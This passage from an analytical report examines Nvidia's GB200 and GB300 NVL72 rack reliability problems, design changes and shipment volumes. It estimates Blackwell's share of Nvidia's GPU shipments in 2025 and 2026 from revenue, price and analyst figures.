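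The evidence for faulty connections is better than the evidence for overheating. An anonymous engineer at one of Nvidia's partners told the Financial Times that internal tests had revealed connection problems, which the partner and Nvidia worked on together in about February or March 2025. In August, Patel and Nishball reported that the copper connections were still not very reliable even after an extensive burn-in, a period in which engineers run new hardware hard to expose early failures. Operators also complained that the tools for locating such faults were poor.

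The suppliers had therefore solved the problem well enough to ship racks, but customers were still dealing with it months later. Patel and Nishball urged Nvidia to require stricter tests before manufacturers handed racks over. They also wrote that nobody had yet completed a very large training run on the GB200 NVL72, although they expected considerable improvement by the end of the year. That December, OpenAI released a model trained partly on these racks.

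Nvidia has also had trouble replacing the cables. Tom's Hardware reported in July 2026 that Kyber, a later rack with 144 GPU packages, had slipped to 2028. Kyber uses a rigid circuit board in place of the cables, and signals lose quality as engineers add layers to the board.

### Testing a whole rack

Huang said in May 2025 that a GB200 NVL72 has 1.2 million components and weighs nearly two tons. If an HGX server fails its tests, the manufacturer can set aside that server and its eight GPUs and ship the others, but a fault in an NVL72 can hold back 72 GPUs until someone finds it. Testing each tray separately misses faults that appear only when all the trays run together. The engineers in the Financial Times article blamed the software bugs and some of the connection problems on the difficulty of synchronizing so many processors.

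Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Resolves Technical Issues with Blackwell Rack, Ramps Up Shipments* quotes a SemiAnalysis analyst who blamed Nvidia for the delays, saying it had not given its partners enough time to prepare. The article also cites a January 2025 report by The Information that the first racks had overheated and had connection faults, and that major customers had postponed or cancelled orders.

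Nvidia was at first developing three versions of the rack: the NVL36, the NVL72 and the NVL36x2 hybrid. TweakTown's *NVIDIA 'halting developing' of GB200 NVL36x2 AI servers* summarizes an analyst's report that Nvidia lacked the resources to develop all three and was dropping the hybrid. If the report is right, it helps explain why the NVL72 became the standard rack instead of the hybrid.

The same analyst reported that Nvidia had planned to finish its final quality checks on the two 72-GPU versions by mid-March 2025. This is consistent with Foxconn and other partners saying at the Computex trade fair in May that they had started shipping GB200 racks at the end of the first quarter. On that schedule, large NVL72 shipments in late 2024 were unlikely.

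### What changed in the GB300

Each GPU in the GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory and is 50% faster than the B200 at the 4-bit calculations that many companies use to run trained models. The rack also has faster network cards. In March 2025 TrendForce expected the rack to need 135 to 140 kilowatts, about 10 more than its figure for the GB200.

TrendForce also expected each chip in the GB300 to have its own cold plate. In the GB200, one cooling module covers a Grace CPU and two GPUs, so the change would replace 36 modules per rack with 108 cold plates. TrendForce News' *NVIDIA to Unveil GB300 at GTC*, which relays a report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News, forecast four times as many quick disconnects, which would have added many places for leaks.

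These expectations date from before Nvidia reportedly changed its plans for the circuit board. For the GB300, Nvidia had planned to replace the GB200's board, Bianca, with a new one, Cordelia, that would let technicians replace a single GPU. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*, two suppliers told the Financial Times that Cordelia had caused installation problems and that Nvidia had told its partners in April 2025 it was going back to Bianca. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s High-End “Blackwell Ultra” GB300 AI Servers to Begin Shipping by September*, also mentions trouble with SOCAMM, a new type of memory module that Cordelia would have used.

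The suppliers were anonymous, but Nvidia's public description of the GB300 fits their account. On the May earnings call, Kress said that the GB300 would have the same physical footprint, electrical specifications and mechanical specifications as the GB200. Manufacturers could therefore reuse much of what they had learned. However, with Bianca, technicians can't replace one failed GPU on its own.

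It is less clear what happened to the plan for separate cold plates. In July 2025 TrendForce reported that Fositek was shipping couplings designed for the GB300, but it did not say how many each rack needed.

### When did the GB300 take over?

In its paid report of 11 March 2025, TrendForce expected GB300 racks to ramp up in the fourth quarter because they needed extra testing. In its press release of 18 March, it expected shipments to increase gradually from the third quarter. The two forecasts are consistent if the first racks ship in the third quarter and large volumes follow in the fourth. The date in the press release also depended on suppliers finalizing the SOCAMM design, and the return to Bianca removed that step.

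TrendForce and Nvidia seemed to disagree about how far the GB300 had got by the end of July. On 24 July, TrendForce described the B300 and GB300 as in "sampling and validation". In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, Kress said that production shipments of the GB300 had begun during the quarter that ended on 27 July and that Blackwell Ultra had generated "tens of billions" in revenue.

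Nvidia's other figures make it hard to take "tens of billions" literally. In the quarter to April, its data-center revenue was $39 billion, of which $5 billion came from networking. Blackwell made up nearly 70% of the remaining $34 billion, or about $24 billion. Blackwell revenue then grew by 17%, to about $28 billion in the quarter to July. If even $20 billion of that had come from Blackwell Ultra, it would have made up more than 70% of Blackwell revenue in the quarter when GB300 production shipments began. Yet Nvidia later said the GB300 overtook the GB200 in the following quarter.

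The companies may disagree partly because they were counting different things. Nvidia can record revenue before racks are finished, and TrendForce may have been describing complete racks still being tested. TrendForce's information may also have been a few weeks old. But neither explanation makes $20 billion plausible. Kress probably meant Blackwell as a whole, which earned tens of billions, or was speaking loosely.

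Kress's account of the factories supports TrendForce's description of the racks. She said manufacturers converted production to the GB300 in late July and early August, so most of the change came at the very end of the quarter or after it. By 27 August, she said, output was "back at full speed", at about 1,000 racks a week. The word "back" suggests that production had slowed during the conversion.

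The GB300 then overtook the GB200 less than six months after Nvidia sent the first GB300 samples to large cloud companies in early May. In NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress reported that the GB300 had passed the GB200 in the quarter to late October and brought in roughly two-thirds of all Blackwell revenue. Its share of rack revenue alone was probably higher, since the Blackwell total includes HGX servers. The third-quarter date in TrendForce's press release was therefore closer than the fourth-quarter date in its paid report.

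## What shipped, and did Blackwell reach 80%?

Manufacturers shipped roughly 27,000 GB200 and GB300 racks in 2025. Blackwell probably made up between 70% and 80% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments that year, a little less than TrendForce forecast. Both figures are estimates, because Nvidia reports revenue in detail but rarely says how many racks or GPUs it ships. Without the cheap H20 chip, Blackwell's share would have passed 80%.

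### How many racks shipped in 2025?

GB200 rack shipments started slowly in 2025. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI server shipments* (2025) reports about 1,000 racks for the first quarter and 1,500 for April alone. Foxconn shipped about 1,000 of April's racks, Quanta 300 to 400 and Wistron about 150. The numbers come from an unnamed US brokerage via a post on X and cover only Taiwanese manufacturers, so they may be somewhat low.

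Morgan Stanley, which estimates each manufacturer's output, has a better figure for the full year. In December 2025 the bank put the total at 27,300 GB200 and GB300 racks, down from 28,000. Reportify's *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in November* (2025) attributes the cut mainly to a change in the bank's fourth-quarter forecast for Quanta. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025) gives the bank's November estimate as about 5,500 racks, 29% more than in October. That implies about 9,800 racks for the two months together, more than a third of the year's total.

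Only December was still a forecast at that point, so the final total is probably close to 27,300. In a later update, Morgan Stanley (2026) measures output in "NVL72-equivalent" racks, presumably counting two NVL36 racks as one. At 72 GPUs each, 27,300 racks hold 1.97 million GPUs.

### Nvidia's 1,000 racks a week

Nvidia's statements suggest faster production. On its May 2025 earnings call, Kress said that the largest cloud companies were "each" deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. This cannot be literally true. If four companies had kept up that pace for a 13-week quarter, they would have received 52,000 racks with 3.7 million GPUs. At $37,500 per GPU, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for the GB200, those GPUs would have cost $140 billion. Nvidia's compute revenue, which is its data-center revenue minus networking, was about $34 billion that quarter.

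Kress more likely meant that these companies were deploying 1,000 racks a week between them. Even that must have been a peak rate. Thirteen weeks at that rate would come to 936,000 GPUs worth $35 billion, but Blackwell revenue from May to July was about $28 billion, including GPUs for HGX servers.

NVIDIA's August rate of about 1,000 racks a week in total, which the company expected to rise, fits its revenue better, since its Blackwell sales from August to October would pay for just under a million GPUs. The rate fits the analysts' counts less well. It equals about 4,300 racks a month, roughly Morgan Stanley's figure for October, but if December's output matched November's, the bank's annual total and the brokerage's early figures leave only about 9,500 racks for May to September, or 1,900 a month.

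Nvidia may have counted racks as they came off the production line, before the manufacturers finished testing them, while the bank counted them later. The bank's estimates may also miss some smaller manufacturers, in which case 27,300 is too low.

### Estimating Blackwell's share of GPUs

The estimate below divides the revenue from each type of GPU by its price to get a rough number of units. It covers Nvidia's fiscal 2026, which ran from late January 2025 to 25 January 2026.

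Nvidia's compute revenue was about $34 billion in each of the first two quarters of fiscal 2026 and $43 billion in the third, which matches Epoch AI's total of $111 billion for the three. NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reports data-center revenue of $75 billion, up 21% from the previous quarter, which implies about $62 billion for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026. Networking made up 16% of data-center revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and 20% in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Assuming 18% for the fourth quarter leaves about $51 billion for compute.

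Of this revenue, Blackwell brought in about $24 billion in the first quarter and $28 billion in the second. In the third quarter NVIDIA reported about $2 billion from Hopper, which leaves $41 billion for Blackwell. Sales of the H20, a Hopper chip, were $4.6 billion, $650 million and $50 million in the first three quarters. For the fourth quarter, the estimate assumes that Hopper revenue stayed at $2 billion and that there were no H20 sales. The rest of the Hopper revenue is attributed to the H100 and H200.

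The estimate uses Epoch AI's average 2025 prices of $11,400 for an H20 and $25,600 for an H100 or H200. For Blackwell, it uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, such as $43,500 per GPU for the GB300, which has a range of $38,000 to $49,000. It treats all Blackwell revenue in the first two quarters as GB200 revenue. From the third quarter, it treats two-thirds as GB300 revenue, the proportion Nvidia reported for that quarter.

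Each cell in the middle three columns shows revenue in billions of dollars, then thousands of GPUs.

| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | Blackwell | H100 and H200 | H20 | Blackwell's share of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | 24.0 / 640 | 5.4 / 211 | 4.6 / 404 | 51% |
| May to July 2025 | 28.0 / 747 | 5.35 / 209 | 0.65 / 57 | 74% |
| August to October 2025 | 41.0 / 993 | 1.95 / 76 | 0.05 / 4 | 93% |
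| November 2025 to January 2026 | 49.0 / 1,187 | 2.0 / 78 | 0 / 0 | 94% |
| Full year | 142.0 / 3,567 | 14.7 / 574 | 5.3 / 465 | 77% |

Blackwell's share of units for the fiscal year comes to 77%, although its share of revenue is 88%. Much of the difference comes from the H20, which made up 10% of the GPUs but only 3% of the revenue. Without the H20, Blackwell's share of units rises to 86%, but TrendForce most likely counts the H20.

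Blackwell's share depends on the prices assumed. It is 82% with Blackwell at the bottom of Epoch AI's price ranges and Hopper at the top, and 73% with Blackwell at the top and Hopper at the bottom.

The revenue figures also contain a small inconsistency. The table shows almost the same revenue from Hopper chips (H100 and H200) in the first two quarters, but Nvidia reported that shipments of these chips rose in the second. Nvidia's 17% growth figure for Blackwell may include networking equipment, which would make the table's Blackwell revenue for that quarter too high. Moving $1.5 billion from Blackwell to Hopper would lower Blackwell's annual share by about one percentage point.

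US export rules had a larger effect. In August 2025 Nvidia said it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political obstacles disappeared, but it sold $50 million. At $11,400 each, the extra sales would have added 170,000 to 440,000 Hopper GPUs and cut Blackwell's share for the year to 71–75%.

### Calendar 2025

TrendForce's forecast of over 80% was for calendar 2025, which began almost four weeks before Nvidia's fiscal year. The difference matters because Blackwell was growing so fast. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Blackwell brought in $11 billion, about a third of sales, and most of the GPUs were Hopper. By January 2026, more than nine in ten GPUs were Blackwell. Compared with the fiscal year, the calendar year includes several more weeks of mostly Hopper shipments at the start and leaves out several weeks of mostly Blackwell shipments at the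 end.

If each quarter's shipments are spread evenly over its days, Blackwell made up about 72% of units in calendar 2025, or 82% without the H20. The true figure is probably about a percentage point higher, because Blackwell shipments were still ramping up and must have been a larger share of the total in January 2025 than in November 2024. But even with the prices in Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Blackwell, its calendar-year share including the H20 is only 77%.

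### Checking the estimate against other counts

The revenue method implies that Nvidia had shipped about 2.67 million Blackwell GPUs by the end of October 2025, including those from the quarter before fiscal 2026. Epoch AI's own estimate is 2.54 million, made up of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s. The two estimates are close mainly because they use the same revenue and nearly the same prices.

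Epoch AI also gives more weight to Kress's remark about "tens of billions" in Blackwell Ultra revenue. It assigns perhaps half of Blackwell's revenue from May to July to Ultra, the more expensive chip, which lowers its count. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI warns that most of its 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, though it is more confident in its Nvidia numbers than in those for any other company.

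Jensen Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs by the same date is a more independent check, because it came from the company's own count. Epoch AI must be right to read it as a count of dies, because 6 million packages at $37,500 each would have cost $225 billion, and Blackwell revenue up to that point was only about $104 billion, based on the figures above. If Nvidia shipped 3 million packages, that revenue works out to an average of about $34,700 per package.

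That average is low for a period when many customers were already buying the GB300. One likely explanation is that Nvidia sold more Blackwell GPUs for ordinary servers, which are cheaper, than Epoch AI assumed. Using Huang's figure of 3 million Blackwell GPUs would raise Blackwell's share to 79% for the fiscal year and 74% for calendar 2025.

### How many Blackwell GPUs went into racks?

The 1.97 million GPUs in Morgan Stanley's rack count are about 59% of the 3.3 million Blackwell GPUs that the revenue method gives for calendar 2025. This is a majority, but it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's description of the NVL72 as the "overwhelmingly popular" form of Blackwell.

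Timing explains part of the gap, because Nvidia can book GPUs before their racks are ready. If the racks ran one month behind the chips at year-end, about 400,000 more GPUs would have been on their way into racks, which would bring the proportion to about 71%. Most of the rest probably went into HGX servers.

Wccftech's *Here is what Wall Street analysts are forecasting about NVIDIA's GB200* reports that HSBC analyst Frank Lee cut his fiscal 2026 forecast from 35,000 racks to 30,000, but thought Nvidia could offset the slower start by selling more B200 GPUs in HGX systems in the first half of the year.

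### The results for 2026 so far

Nvidia has reported results for three quarters that fall almost entirely in 2026. These allow a partial test of TrendForce's forecast that Blackwell would make up 71% of the year's high-end GPUs, Rubin 22% and Hopper 7%.

| Quarter | Data-center revenue | Rubin | Hopper sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2026 | $75 billion | none | none |
| May to July 2026 | $89 billion | none | less than $0.9 billion |
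| August to October 2026 | $107.6 billion | nearly $20 billion | $2.4 billion |

The total for the latest quarter comes from Nvidia's results of 17 November, and the Rubin and Hopper figures come from AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the call that followed. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) dates the first production shipments of Rubin to August 2026. Nvidia described Rubin as the fastest product ramp in its history. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies took about a month to bring Rubin into production, half as long as the first Blackwell racks took.

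Rubin's $20 billion is about 19% of data-center revenue for the quarter, and Rubin's share over the three quarters together is about 7%. The quarterly figure isn't directly comparable with TrendForce's 22%, which is a forecast share of units over a whole year, because Rubin was on sale for only part of that year and revenue share differs from unit share.

Rubin's share of GPUs is lower still because Rubin is expensive. Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Epoch AI cites prices of $3 million to $4 million for a GB300 rack, and TrendForce expected a Rubin rack to cost about twice as much. At $6 million to $8 million each, $20 billion would buy between 2,500 and 3,300 racks, which hold 180,000 to 240,000 GPUs. The number would be somewhat higher if part of the rack price goes to other suppliers.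 This estimate roughly fits Ian Buck's statement in December that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month.

Blackwell's volume was far larger. Compute revenue was $60 billion in the first of the three quarters and about $71 billion in the second, when networking grew by 18%. If networking remained about a fifth of data-center revenue, compute revenue was about $86 billion in the third. Subtracting Rubin and the Hopper sales to China from the three-quarter total leaves roughly $194 billion, enough for about 4.5 million Blackwell GPUs at $43,500 each. This estimate is probably a little high because compute revenue also includes CPUs that Nvidia sells separately and some Hopper sales outside China.

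For Blackwell's 2026 share to be 71%, Nvidia would have to ship at least 1.8 million Rubin and Hopper GPUs during the year, even if it had sold no Blackwell GPUs after October. Rubin and the Hopper chips for China add up to only 300,000 to 400,000 so far, and Nvidia has stopped shipping Hopper to China. If Rubin alone made up the difference, the additional GPUs would sell for more than $115 billion, while Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter that ends in January 2027. Blackwell's share for 2026 will therefore almost certainly be well above 71%, and Rubin's well below 22%.

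TrendForce also expected GB300 racks to lead Nvidia's shipments in 2026, and that forecast looks more accurate so far. Nvidia reported particularly strong demand for the GB300 NVL72 in the spring, and production shipments of Rubin did not begin until August. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast 70,000–80,000 racks for 2026, which Wallstreetcn reports was raised from 60,000–70,000. The new forecast also looks plausible. It implies 5.0 to 5.8 million GPUs, compared with the roughly 4.5 million Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia sold, in racks and other servers, in the three quarters to October.
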